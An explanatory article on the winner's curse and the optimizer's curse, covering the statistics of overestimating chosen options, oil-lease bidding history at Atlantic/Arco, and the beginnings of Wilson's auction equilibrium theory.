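# The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse: why chosen options are overestimated

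## Estimates, true values and types of auction

The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse are related effects in which people overestimate the value of what they end up with because of how they chose it. The winner's curse occurs in auctions, while the optimizer's curse can affect anyone who compares several options and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Neither requires optimism or incompetence, because selecting among estimates produces both effects even when the estimates are right on average.

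The standard example is oil drilling, which Thaler (1988) sets out as follows in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies want the drilling rights to the same tract. The rights are worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much oil lies underground, so each company asks its own experts for an estimate. Suppose the rights are worth $50 million and the five companies' estimates are $30, $40, $50, $60 and $70 million. The average estimate is exactly right, but the company that overestimates the most, at $70 million, will probably bid the most and win the rights. If all five companies bid 80% of their estimates, the winner pays $56 million and loses $6 million. If all five bid 60%, the winner pays $42 million and makes $8 million, far less than the $28 million profit its experts' estimate implied. Thaler counts both outcomes as a curse, though the second is milder. The ratio of a bid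 to the bidder's own estimate, 0.8 or 0.6 here, is the *bid fraction*.

### True value, estimate and error

The example stipulates that the tract is worth $50 million, but it is less obvious what such a figure could mean for a real tract that nobody has drilled. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), the paper that introduced the term, defines an option's *true value* as the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. (An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.) Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces this definition in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The *value estimate* is the figure a real analyst produces before the choice, perhaps from a $50,000 consulting study where the full calculation would cost millions. For a business project, the estimate is often a *net present value*, the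 sum of the project's future receipts minus its costs, with later amounts marked down more.

A true value in this sense is different from an outcome. A tract with a one-in-five chance of yielding $250 million and a four-in-five chance of yielding nothing has a true value of $50 million, although no company that drills it will receive that amount. A company therefore learns very little from one dry hole about whether its estimate was too high. Smith and Winkler treat the outcome as a random draw around the true value and call the gap between outcome and estimate the "postdecision surprise". Only the average surprise over many decisions shows whether the estimates tended to be too high. Tani objected to the word "true" in 1978 because even a complete analysis depends on what the decision maker knows, so its result is partly subjective. Smith and Winkler acknowledge this but keep the word because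 it is standard.

The *error* of an estimate is the estimate minus the true value. In the oil example the five errors are −20, −10, 0, +10 and +20 million dollars. Their *standard deviation* measures how widely they spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the average error, which here is about $14 million. When errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, roughly two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of their average. A noisier estimate is one whose errors have a larger standard deviation.

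An estimate is *conditionally unbiased* when it equals the true value on average, whatever that true value happens to be. Smith and Winkler write the condition as

E[V_i | μ_1, …, μ_n] = μ_i

where V_i is the estimate for option i, μ_i is its true value, E stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "given". If a hundred equally good teams of geologists surveyed a $50 million tract, their figures would average about 50; on a $10 million tract they would average about 10. This is stricter than it may look. A lazy expert who values every tract in a basin at the basin's average of $40 million will be right on average across the basin, yet that expert's figures are too high for every poor tract and too low for every rich one. The condition also describes estimates before anyone selects among them. It covers all the figures in the filing cabinet, including those on which nobody ever acts.

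In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is what someone believes about a value before seeing the estimate, for instance from the record of similar tracts nearby. A *posterior* is what they believe after using Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the estimate. If comparable tracts have averaged $40 million and a survey estimates $70 million, a sensible posterior average usually lies between the two, closer to $40 million when the survey is noisy. Ben-Haim raises the difficulty of where the probabilities for the prior should come from.

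### One chooser and several options

The optimizer's curse arises when one chooser picks from several options using estimates of their value. For example, a company might survey five tracts and take the one with the highest estimate. A tract can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, and usually both contribute. Smith and Winkler show that the chooser should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased.

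The same thing happens with experiments. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) consider firms that test several treatments, such as different versions of a web page, on randomly assigned groups of people and then adopt the one that did best. The winner's average in the experiment overstates how well it will do later, because part of its lead was luck in the sample.

Gelman, in a 2026 blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the fault lies in the forecast and that the decision may still be the best available. The naive estimate of its value is too high because the chooser selected on what looked good. *Disappointment* is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, and *expected disappointment* is its average. *Regret* is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one.

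Suppose option A is worth 50 and option B is worth 55, and the estimates come out at 62 for A and 58 for B. The chooser takes A. The disappointment is 12 and the regret is 5. Berman and colleagues add a third gap, between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, which is 7 here, and they derive an identity: disappointment minus this gap always equals regret. A chooser can have plenty of disappointment and no regret at all. If every option has the same true value, no choice among them can be a mistake, but the highest estimate will still disappoint on average. Likewise, knocking the same amount off every estimate reduces disappointment and leaves regret exactly where it was, because the ranking does not change. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" for what is here disappointment, so the word needs some care.)

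The chooser may also be a computer program. A *world model* predicts what follows from an action, so one can compare actions without taking them. A *planner* is a procedure that searches for the action or sequence of actions that scores best in a world model.

### Several bidders and one object

In a *private-value auction*, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and other people's opinions don't affect that value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its popular account of that year's economics prize, gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. How much one guest would enjoy the evening does not depend on how much another would. In a *common-value auction*, the object is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a private estimate of that worth.

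Oil leases come close to the common-value case. The Academy's longer background paper, *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), in effect suggests a practical test. An oil company that saw a rival's seismic results would probably revise its own estimate, while a bidder for the celebrity dinner has no such reason to. Most real sales mix common and private values. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, gives the example of an oil painting, which the buyer may want both to enjoy at home and to resell one day.

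Auctions differ as well in how they set the price, and three forms matter most for what follows:

- In a *first-price sealed-bid auction* everyone submits one hidden bid. The highest bidder wins and pays that bid.
- In a *second-price sealed-bid auction*, or Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.
- In an *English auction* the price rises in the open until nobody will go higher, and the last bidder left takes the object at that price.

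In a first-price auction with private values, a lower bid leaves more profit if it wins but is less likely to win, and the right balance depends on what the rivals do. A second-price auction removes this trade-off. If the object is worth $100 to a bidder, bidding $90 instead of $100 matters only if the best rival bid lies between $90 and $100, in which case the bidder misses a bargain. Bidding $110 matters only if the best rival bid lies between $100 and $110, in which case the bidder overpays. The best bid is therefore $100, whatever anyone else does. Similarly, the bidder in an English auction should stay in until the price reaches $100 and then stop.

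A common value upsets this advice, because no bidder knows the figure at which to stop, and winning is itself a clue to it. The Academy's background paper works through a case with two bidders. Each one's estimate θ equals the true value β plus a random error that averages zero, and before the auction bidder 1's best guess at the value is simply the estimate θ₁. Both bid more when their estimates are higher. If bidder 1 wins, it follows that bidder 2 had the lower estimate, and the best guess has to come down:

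E[β | θ₁, θ₂ < θ₁] < θ₁

The *adverse selection effect of winning* is that a bidder who wins learns that its estimate was probably among the highest. Thaler and Imas (2025) explain in *The Winner's Curse* that a company's bid matters only if it wins, so the company should ask beforehand what the tract is worth if everybody else thought it was worth less. A bidder who skips that question will tend to pay too much. When firms compete to supply something and the lowest bid wins, as with construction contracts, the danger is underestimating the cost.

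### Where the two curses part

Both curses arise because selection favors options whose value has been overestimated. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 abstract, describes a model built to test a hypothesis about lease sales from three oil-company engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell. They proposed that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued. Its estimates may therefore be right on average over all the tracts it bids on but too high for the ones it wins. The model supported the hypothesis and showed that it holds much more generally. The same reasoning applies to the optimizer's curse, with choosing an option in place of winning a tract.

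A decision analyst who ranks five projects can see all five estimates, but a bidder in a sealed auction sees only its own estimate, and whether it wins depends on the other companies' bids. To correct for the effect, the bidder has to consider how many rivals there are and how they turn their estimates into bids. Imas gave the role of rivals the most weight in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Nobel Laureate Richard Thaler's New Take on the Classic Winner's Curse*, saying that the more people enter, the more likely it is that an extreme optimist wins and loses money.

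An auction also adds a price that depends on the estimate, so an overestimate can lead to a loss. Bidders can guard against this by bidding a low enough fraction of the estimate to profit even on a tract that the experts overrated, but cautious bidders win less often. The pure optimizer's curse involves no such price. An inflated estimate can still do harm there, for instance by persuading someone to pay to switch to a new option that is barely better than the old one. But if the chooser must take one of the options anyway, the only harm may be a false expectation. Both curses can also affect the same buyer. For example, a company that surveys ten tracts and bids only on the most promising has already selected for overestimation once before the auction begins.

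The literature does not separate the names this clearly. In a "terminological aside" in an earlier version of Kagel's survey, under the same title, Kagel and Levin (2001) use "winner's curse" for a mistake, the systematic failure to allow for the adverse selection effect: "you win, you lose money, and you curse." They complain that many economists, especially theorists, use it instead for a statistical fact, the difference between what a bidder would expect the object to be worth before the auction and what the same bidder should expect on winning. That difference exists even for bidders who allow for it perfectly and lose nothing. The Academy's background paper uses the term in the theorists' way.

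Whether rational bidders can suffer a winner's curse depends on how the term is defined. Thaler and Imas write that the curse cannot occur if all the bidders are fully rational. This is correct in Kagel and Levin's sense, which makes the curse's occurrence an empirical question. It is false in the theorists' sense, because rational bidders also face the statistical effect and bid lower to allow for it. Thaler's milder version of the curse falls between the two. A rational winner may well find the tract worth less than its experts estimated, but it expected this when it bid and so has no reason to be disappointed.

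From here on, *winner's curse* means the loss that auction winners suffer when they make the mistake of not allowing for what winning reveals about their estimate. The statistical fact is still called the *adverse selection effect of winning*. Some recent work also uses "winner's curse" for a single chooser's overestimate of the option that ranked highest. Berman and colleagues use it this way throughout their study of experiments, but the effect they measure is called the *optimizer's curse* here.

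## Why the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high

An estimate that is right on average stops being right on average once someone selects it for being high. Smith and Winkler proved this for any number of options in *The optimizer’s curse*. Suppose a chooser has conditionally unbiased estimates V_1, …, V_n of the true values μ_1, …, μ_n and takes option i, the one with the highest estimate. Then

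E[V_i − μ_i | μ_1, …, μ_n] ≥ 0

In words, expected disappointment is never negative, whatever the true values are.

The proof compares the chosen option i with the truly best option, j:

1. Option j is the best, so μ_i is at most μ_j. Therefore V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j.
2. The chooser picked i, so V_j is at most V_i. Therefore V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j.
3. The estimate of j is unbiased, so V_j − μ_j averages zero. The disappointment on i is always at least this large, so its average is at least zero.

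In the earlier example of options A (worth 50, estimated at 62) and B (worth 55, estimated at 58), the three quantities in the proof are 12, 7 and 3, in descending order as they must be.

Every estimate is unbiased, but this helps only with j, because the true values alone determine which option is j. If the analysts repeated their work a thousand times, j would be the same option each time, and the errors in its estimates would cancel out. The chosen option, i, can change from one repetition to the next, and it tends to be an option the analysts overestimated that time.

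Disappointment averages zero only if the best option is certain to have the highest estimate, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. Options that tie for best also fail this condition, because none of them is certain to have the highest estimate.

Berman and colleagues reach a slightly stronger conclusion. By Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages, the highest estimate is, on average, at least as large as the highest true value. The winning estimate is therefore too high, on average, even as a forecast of what a perfect chooser would have obtained. Neither argument requires the errors to be normal, independent or equally large, though all of these affect the size of the disappointment.

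Others had come close to the result before 2006. Brown published a two-page note in 1974 on an apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital projects. In 1984, Harrison and March published *Decision making and postdecision surprises*, from which Smith and Winkler took the idea of postdecision surprise, which brings some elation when positive and disappointment when negative. The surprise averages zero for someone who picks an option at random, but someone who always takes the highest estimate should expect a negative one. Gelman recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* that a paper with much the same analysis, *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and was cited three times in twenty years.

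### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler consider three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. All three estimates fall below zero one time in eight, so the chosen option is overestimated the other seven times. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment because every option is worth zero.

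The calculation works for any number of options. The highest of n independent estimates lies below some figure v only if all n of them do. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate lies below v, the chance for the highest is F(v) multiplied by itself n times. Ben-Haim derives from this the probability density of the highest estimate:

g(v) = n F(v)^(n−1) f(v)

Here f(v) is the density of a single estimate, and the factor in front of it is how many times as common the value v is in the chosen option as in an option picked at random. With three options, the factor is about 2.1 for an overestimate of one standard deviation (v = 1) and about 0.08 for an underestimate of the same size (v = −1).

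Expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so one set of figures, multiplied by that standard deviation, covers every case of this kind. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the figures for up to 200 draws. *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) gives the figure for 1,000 draws, and *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives it for a million.

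| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

If three tracts are worth $50 million each and the errors have a standard deviation of $10 million, the highest estimate will average $58.5 million. With 30 such tracts it will average about $70 million.

The expected overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 1,000 options to a million adds only 1.62 standard deviations. A common shortcut, the square root of twice the natural logarithm of n, gives 5.26 for a million options, and DasGupta and colleagues recommend dropping it unless n is "fantastically large". Disappointment also becomes more certain as the number of options grows. Grossmann calculates that the highest of 1,000 draws lies between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above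 the mean in 95% of cases, so someone choosing among 1,000 equally good options will almost certainly make a large overestimate.

All these figures assume independent normal errors of equal size and options of equal value. The normal assumption matters a great deal when there are many options, because the result then depends on how often very large errors occur. DasGupta and colleagues also consider the Cauchy distribution, an extreme case where very large values are so common that no average exists. For it, the median of the highest draw is roughly proportional to the number of draws, about 4.7 for ten and about 460 for a thousand. Few real estimates have errors that extreme, but someone who searches a thousand options and relies on the figure of 3.24 assumes that very large errors almost never happen.

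### Why separation and shared errors reduce it

Options with equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates would not distinguish them. Smith and Winkler therefore also looked at three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the errors as before. The disappointment figures they published in 2006 were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out to them. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures, some of which appear below. The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim reproduces them.

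| Separation Δ, in standard deviations | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With the correction, the expected disappointment shrinks considerably more slowly as the separation grows. At a separation of 1 it is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At a separation of 2, the chooser picks the best option more than nine times in ten but should still expect a disappointment of a fifth of a standard deviation.

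The bias is smaller when the options' true values are far apart, because an error can affect the choice only if it changes the ranking. When the best option is three standard deviations ahead of the next, it will nearly always rank first whether analysts overestimate or underestimate it, so the errors in its estimate nearly cancel on average.

Errors that all the options share have a similar effect. Smith and Winkler give the example of a company comparing several ways to develop an oil field. Every plan's value depends on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, all the plans look too good, and none gains an advantage over the others.

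They illustrate this with two options of equal value. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say $10 million. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time, and the chooser then picks an overestimated option. Both estimates are too low the other quarter of the time, so the expected disappointment is ¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = $5 million. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the expected disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, so the chooser is always disappointed by $10 million.

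Real errors are usually part shared and part separate, and only the separate part contributes to expected disappointment. Suppose three equally good options have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and half the variance (the standard deviation squared) is shared. The separate part then has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The shared part still makes individual forecasts wrong, possibly very wrong, but the error can go in either direction.

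### When the choice itself suffers

With three equally good options, the expected disappointment of 0.85 involves no regret. When the options differ in value, some of the disappointment comes from choosing a worse one. Berman and colleagues' identity, together with their result from Jensen's inequality, implies that expected regret cannot exceed expected disappointment when the estimates are unbiased. As the options move apart, expected disappointment shrinks, but regret makes up a larger share of it. At a separation of 1, the chooser picks a wrong option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 by doing so, which accounts for at least half of the expected disappointment of 0.54. At a separation of 3, mistakes are rare, but each means a loss of at least 3, and they account for most of the expected disappointment of 0.07.

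The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet when the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and recommend adopting the one with the better raw average if the aim is to minimize regret.

Unequal errors are more dangerous. Suppose a company has one well-studied project worth $10 million, which it has valued exactly. It also has ten speculative projects worth $5 million each, whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $10 million. All eleven estimates are unbiased. The well-studied project ranks first only if all ten speculative estimates fall below $10 million. Each has a 69% chance of doing so, so the chance that all ten do is about 2.5%. The company therefore nearly always picks a speculative project and gives up $5 million. The winning estimate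 averages about $20 million, so the project is also worth about $15 million less than the company expected.

Knowing more about the good project makes this worse. If its estimate were as noisy as the others, a lucky error would put it first nearly one time in five, but an exact estimate has no error to raise it above the others. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favors the projects the company understands least, unless it first adjusts the estimates for their noise. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that a lower but more accurate estimate may rank first after such an adjustment, which is usually shrinkage towards an average.

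Many businesses face a version of this problem. Berman and colleagues describe "champion-challenger" experiments, in which a firm compares new variations with a default that it has tested and improved. The firm knows much less about the challengers than about the default, and most of them are unlikely to beat it. But ignoring noisy options altogether would be a mistake if their true values differ widely. If one of the ten speculative projects had been worth $60 million, its estimate would probably have stood out despite the noise, and the search would have paid for itself many times over.

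### Accepting everything above a hurdle

Companies often approve every project whose estimate clears a hurdle, such as a net present value above zero, rather than looking for the single best one. This also produces overestimates. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) named the effect after the satisficer, someone who accepts any option that is good enough, and defined it as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses a prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold.

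For a project with a given true value, the hurdle removes the low estimates and keeps the high ones, so the average of those that remain must be higher than the true value. This holds for any hurdle, positive or not, that the estimates sometimes fail to clear, even with a single project and no rival bidders.

Suppose the hurdle is a net present value of zero and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $10 million. The results for projects of different true values are as follows.

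| True value of the project | Chance of approval | Average overestimate if approved |
|---|---|---|
| −$10 million | 16% | $15.3 million |
| $0 | 50% | $8.0 million |
| $10 million | 84% | $2.9 million |
| $20 million | 98% | $0.6 million |

The overestimate is largest for the approved projects that the company should have rejected, because only a large error could have raised their estimates above the hurdle. Excellent projects are barely overestimated. The amount by which approved projects fall short of their estimates, as a group, therefore depends on how many mediocre projects people propose.

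Marks calls this the most general of the three curses. One can see why by treating the highest rival estimate as a hurdle that the chosen option has to clear, just as the winner of an auction has to clear a hurdle set by the other bidders. Unlike a hurdle set by rival estimates, a hurdle fixed in advance does not move when all the estimates share an error. In the oil-field example, overestimating the oil in the ground left the ranking of the development plans roughly the same, but it could still lead the company to develop a field that it should have left alone.

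Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, argues that managers who seem too cautious about innovation may be maximizing profit. If their valuations contain random error and a randomly chosen innovation would be worse than the status quo, they should reject any innovation that does not look substantially better. More successful firms should set a higher threshold because they have more to lose from a bad change. Rasmusen adds that, other things equal, these firms will spend less on research and adopt fewer innovations.

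A company that raises its hurdle may approve better projects but see larger shortfalls against its forecasts. In the example above, raising the hurdle from zero to $10 million cuts the approval rate for projects worth −$10 million from 16% to about 2%. It also cuts the rate for projects worth $10 million from 84% to 50%, and the estimates for those that pass are now $8 million too high on average, up from $2.9 million.

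## How an oil company learned to bid below its own estimates

At a sale of Gulf of Mexico drilling leases in the early 1960s, the Atlantic Refining Company won almost everything it bid for. The purchases strained its budget for a couple of years, and the company concluded that it had overbid. Ed Capen, a researcher there, later told the story to AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Managers asked the research department how to avoid overbidding again, and Bill Campbell took on the task.

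Campbell started from the work of Lawrence Friedman, whose doctorate was on bidding. Friedman's *A Competitive-Bidding Strategy* (1956) sets out a method for finding the best sealed bid from rivals' past bidding patterns. Another Gulf sale soon followed, and Campbell, following Friedman, cut the bids by about 30%. Other departments were also trying to fix the problem, unaware of each other's efforts. The geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of success, and the geophysicists shrank the targets. Capen thinks the bookkeepers may also have raised the discount rate, which makes future income count for less. After these reductions, Atlantic bought nothing at this sale.

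Each cut may have been sensible on its own, but the cuts compounded. If four groups each take 30% off, the bid ends up at 24% of the original estimate. None of the groups can see this happening, because each receives a figure that looks like an unadjusted estimate. A company therefore has to make the correction once, when it sets the bid, and leave the estimates alone.

### The error in Friedman's model

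Friedman wrote mainly about contracts, where the lowest bid wins. Sugrue (1977), in *The Design and Evaluation of Three Competitive Bidding Models*, gives the central formula for the expected profit from a bid of x:

E(x) = p(x) (x − c′)

Here p(x) is the chance of winning and c′ is the expected cost of doing the work. For a lease, the profit is the tract's value minus the bid. Friedman calculated p(x) by multiplying the chances of beating each rival, which is correct only if those events are independent.

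They are not independent when the bidder is unsure what the object is worth. Engelbrecht-Wiggans, in *Auctions and Bidding Models*, explains that a company that outbids one rival has probably bid too high, and so has probably outbid several others as well. Capen, Clapp and Campbell were perhaps the first to notice this. (Bob Clapp had joined Campbell at Atlantic from MIT's business school.)

Suppose five companies have equally good estimates and all bid the same fraction of them. Each company beats any given rival half the time, so Friedman's method gives it a ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ chance, or about 6%, of beating all four. But one of the five has to win, and each is equally likely to, so the true chance is 20%. In 1967 Gates proposed a different formula for construction bids, which gives exactly 20% here. Gates offered no derivation at first, and a long dispute followed over which formula was right.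 Engelbrecht-Wiggans suspects that neither is right in general, though each may be a reasonable approximation in some settings.

The formula's second weakness, which matters more for an oil company, is that it uses the same expected cost c′ whether or not the bidder wins. Friedman allowed for uncertainty about the cost, but not for the adverse selection effect of winning.

### The 20,000-trial model

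After correcting Friedman's error, Campbell and Clapp built a *Monte Carlo* model, which estimates an average by simulating an uncertain process many times. It works roughly as follows:

1. Fix the true value of a tract and the number of rivals.
2. Draw a random estimate of that value for each company.
3. Multiply each estimate by the company's bid fraction.
4. Give the tract to the highest bidder. If that is one's own company, record the true value minus the bid as its profit. Otherwise record zero.
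5. Repeat this 20,000 times and average the profits, then try other bid fractions and keep the one with the highest average.

The estimates in step 2 follow a *lognormal distribution*, which means their logarithms follow a bell curve. An estimate is therefore as likely to be double the typical figure as half of it. Engelbrecht-Wiggans justifies the lognormal on theoretical grounds, because if geologists multiply several uncertain quantities to get a value, the product will be approximately lognormal. Sugrue objects that the engineers' 1971 paper presented no evidence for the choice. Capen says the engineers had seen the pattern in actual bids, and Engelbrecht-Wiggans cites later statistical work on oil leases that supports it.

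The same calculation can be written as an integral, a sum over every bid x that the company might end up making:

expected profit = ∫ (V − x) g(x) F₁(x) F₂(x) … Fₙ(x) dx

V is the true value, g(x) is the probability density of the company's own bid at its chosen fraction, and Fᵢ(x) is the chance that rival i bids less than x. This formula also multiplies the chances of beating each rival, which is valid here because the true value and the company's own bid are both held fixed, so only each rival's separate error remains uncertain. Capen had the integral by 1971, but the company lacked the computing power to evaluate it and kept using simulations.

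### A worked example

Suppose a tract is worth $100 million and a company faces four rivals, each of which bids 30% of its own estimate. All five companies' estimates are right on average, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of the estimates then lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median estimate. Evaluating the integral for four different bid fractions gives these results:

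| Fraction bid | Chance of winning | Average estimate when it wins | Average price paid | Expected profit per tract bid on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | $149 million | $149 million | −$27 million |
| 60% | 39% | $180 million | $108 million | −$3 million |
| 30% | 20% | $247 million | $74 million | $5 million |
| 15% | 8% | $358 million | $54 million | $4 million |

A company that bids 60% of its estimate loses an average of $8 million on each tract it wins, though it expects to make $72 million. The best bid is about 28% of the estimate, but anything between 25% and 30% does nearly as well.

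The third column rises as the bids fall, because a company that bids low wins only when its estimate is far too high. Its records from a period of high bidding would therefore understate the correction it needs once it bids less. Stacked discounts also reduce its chance of winning, as the last row shows. If a company means to bid 30% of its estimate but other departments have already halved that estimate, it bids only 15% of the original, and its chance of winning drops from 20% to 8%.

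The best fraction depends on what the rivals do. A simple assumption is that every bidder uses the same fraction and none could do better by changing only its own. Rothkopf had analyzed bidding this way in 1969. The next table gives that fraction for two levels of uncertainty. In the less uncertain case, about two thirds of the estimates lie within a factor of 1.6 of the median.

| Number of rivals | Less uncertain (log standard deviation 0.5) | More uncertain (log standard deviation 1) |
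|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% |
| 3 | 51% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 28% |
| 9 | 45% | 23% |

Greater uncertainty lowers the best fraction considerably, whatever the number of rivals. Competition has a smaller effect. A second rival raises the best fraction slightly because it makes winning cheaply harder. As more rivals join, the winner's estimate is likely to be further above the true value, and this eventually outweighs the need to outbid them, so the best fraction falls. In AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, John Kagel likewise advises companies to take a little more off their bids when there are more than two or three bidders. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, in a passage that Thaler quotes, write that a company may feel fine about winning against two or three others but should feel "ill" if it wins against 50.

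These fractions are reliable only if the assumption about rivals is. Sugrue warns that a single "spiteful or ignorant" competitor can make Rothkopf's approach useless. If the four rivals in the worked example bid 50% of their estimates instead of 30%, a company that matched them would lose an average of about $5 million on each tract it bid for. It would do best to bid about 19% of its estimates, and it would then win very rarely.

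Dougherty and Nozaki published a way to find the best fraction without simulation in 1975. They used another skewed distribution, the gamma, in place of the lognormal. In the special case where the rivals' errors have a standard deviation equal to the true value, Sugrue reports a formula for the expected gain, which with the true value set to 1 can be written as

gain = Σ (−1)^k C(n,k) B_k^(−r) (1 − c/B_k), where B_k = 1 + kc/(rd)

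The sum runs from k = 0 to the number of rivals, n. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k rivals from n, c is the company's own bid fraction, d is the rivals' fraction, and 1/r is the variance of the company's own estimate. If there are four rivals, r = 1 and everyone uses the same fraction, the best fraction is 29%. This is close to the 28% in the table, so the result does not depend on the lognormal assumption. In the same year, *On Competitive Bidding* gave formal support to the engineers' underlying claim.

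### The 30% rule and the case for publishing it

Capen sums up the company's strategy as bidding about 30% of the estimated value, with adjustments for competition and uncertainty. This is a much larger correction than Campbell's first, which left about 70%.

Capen, Clapp and Campbell made the case publicly in 1971 in *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, which introduced the term "winner's curse". They argued that a company cannot count on its underestimates to make up for its overestimates. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties*, they thought the two would balance only without competition.

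They also claimed that the industry's results fitted this account. Leaving out the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper, they wrote that the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union". Later studies of the same leases disagree about how poor the returns were. Lohrenz and Oden's *Bidding and production relationships for federal OCS leases* (1973) provided some early support. It found that the Gulf leases with the most and highest bids tended to produce more revenue, but less per dollar paid for them.

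The paper's other evidence was the spread of the bids. Thaler reports that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest, and sometimes 100 times. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%.

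Thaler is right that these figures don't prove anyone irrational. In the worked example, the highest of five bids is typically about ten times the lowest and nearly twice the second-highest, even if every company bids a careful 30% of its estimate. Wide gaps between bids are evidence that the estimates were very noisy, and so that companies needed to make a large correction, but they don't show whether companies were already making one.

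At Atlantic, which merged with Richfield in 1966 and became known as Arco, the lawyers and some managers at first did not want to share the strategy, but the researchers saw an advantage in telling everyone. According to Capen, the vice president for research recognized the plan as "legalized collusion". If every company lowered its bids, the industry would pay the government less for tracts. Kagel's explanation of the curse suggests why this could work without any agreement about who gets which tract. If every company cuts its bid by the same percentage, the one with the highest estimate still wins but pays less.

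Capen presented the idea to the Society of Petroleum Engineers in 1970 by asking an audience of 600 to guess the speaker's weight. Some guessed too high and more guessed too low. Managers were harder to persuade, because a lower bid is less likely to win. Capen complains that many would rather buy leases than maximize profit. The results of a sale often take five to ten years to emerge, by which time the people responsible have moved on.

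Arco nevertheless used the method from 1967 until its merger with BP more than thirty years later. Capen, one of the method's inventors, recalls that it saved the company about $300 million at one sale, but that figure rests on his own estimate of what would have happened without it. He also cites the company's ability to make reasonable forecasts of how many leases it would win and how much it would spend. Comparing those forecasts with the results tests the model's assumptions about how rivals bid, but not whether the tracts were worth what Arco paid.

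## How rational bidders allow for what winning tells them

Arco looked for the best bid on the assumption that its rivals would keep to their bidding habits. Engelbrecht-Wiggans describes models of this kind as games with one strategic player, in which the rivals' bids are treated as another unknown, like the amount of oil. This approach suits a company that has noticed something its rivals have missed. But once the rivals read the engineers' paper and cut their own bids, the company's best bid changes, and the rivals then have reason to change theirs again.

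Robert Wilson, a Stanford economist, had already worked out where this process could settle. He had trained in decision problems with a single decision maker and then, as he recalls in *Strategic Analysis of Auctions* (Wilson, 2020), came across common values in a case study of offshore oil leases. *Competitive Bidding with Disparate Information* (Wilson, 1969) analyzed sealed bids by companies with different information about the same prize. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a working paper was available in 1966, the year before Arco began using its own method.

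### From a best reply to an equilibrium

A bidder in Wilson's model chooses a rule that gives a bid for every estimate its experts might produce. It will use only one of those bids, but it cannot see its rivals' estimates, so it has to consider what they would bid on any estimate they might hold. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of rules, one for each bidder, in which no bidder could raise its average profit by changing only its own rule. The common bid fractions calculated earlier for oil leases meet this condition if bidders can only multiply their estimates by a fixed number, but Wilson's bidders could use any rule.

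Milgrom (2020), in *Auction Research Evolving*, shows why winning is bad news in this model. Paul Milgrom was Wilson's student and shared the 2020 economics prize with him. The argument assumes only that each bidder's estimate is unbiased, that the errors are independent, and that everyone bids more on a higher estimate:

1. Hold the true value V fixed.
2. A bidder wins only if its bid beats the highest rival bid, so its estimate X has to exceed some cutoff that depends on the rivals' estimates.
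3. The bidder's own error is unrelated to the rivals' errors, so the cutoff is unrelated to it as well. The cutoff therefore works like the hurdle in the satisficer's curse and can only raise the average of the estimates that clear it.

Therefore

E[X | V, the bidder wins] ≥ V

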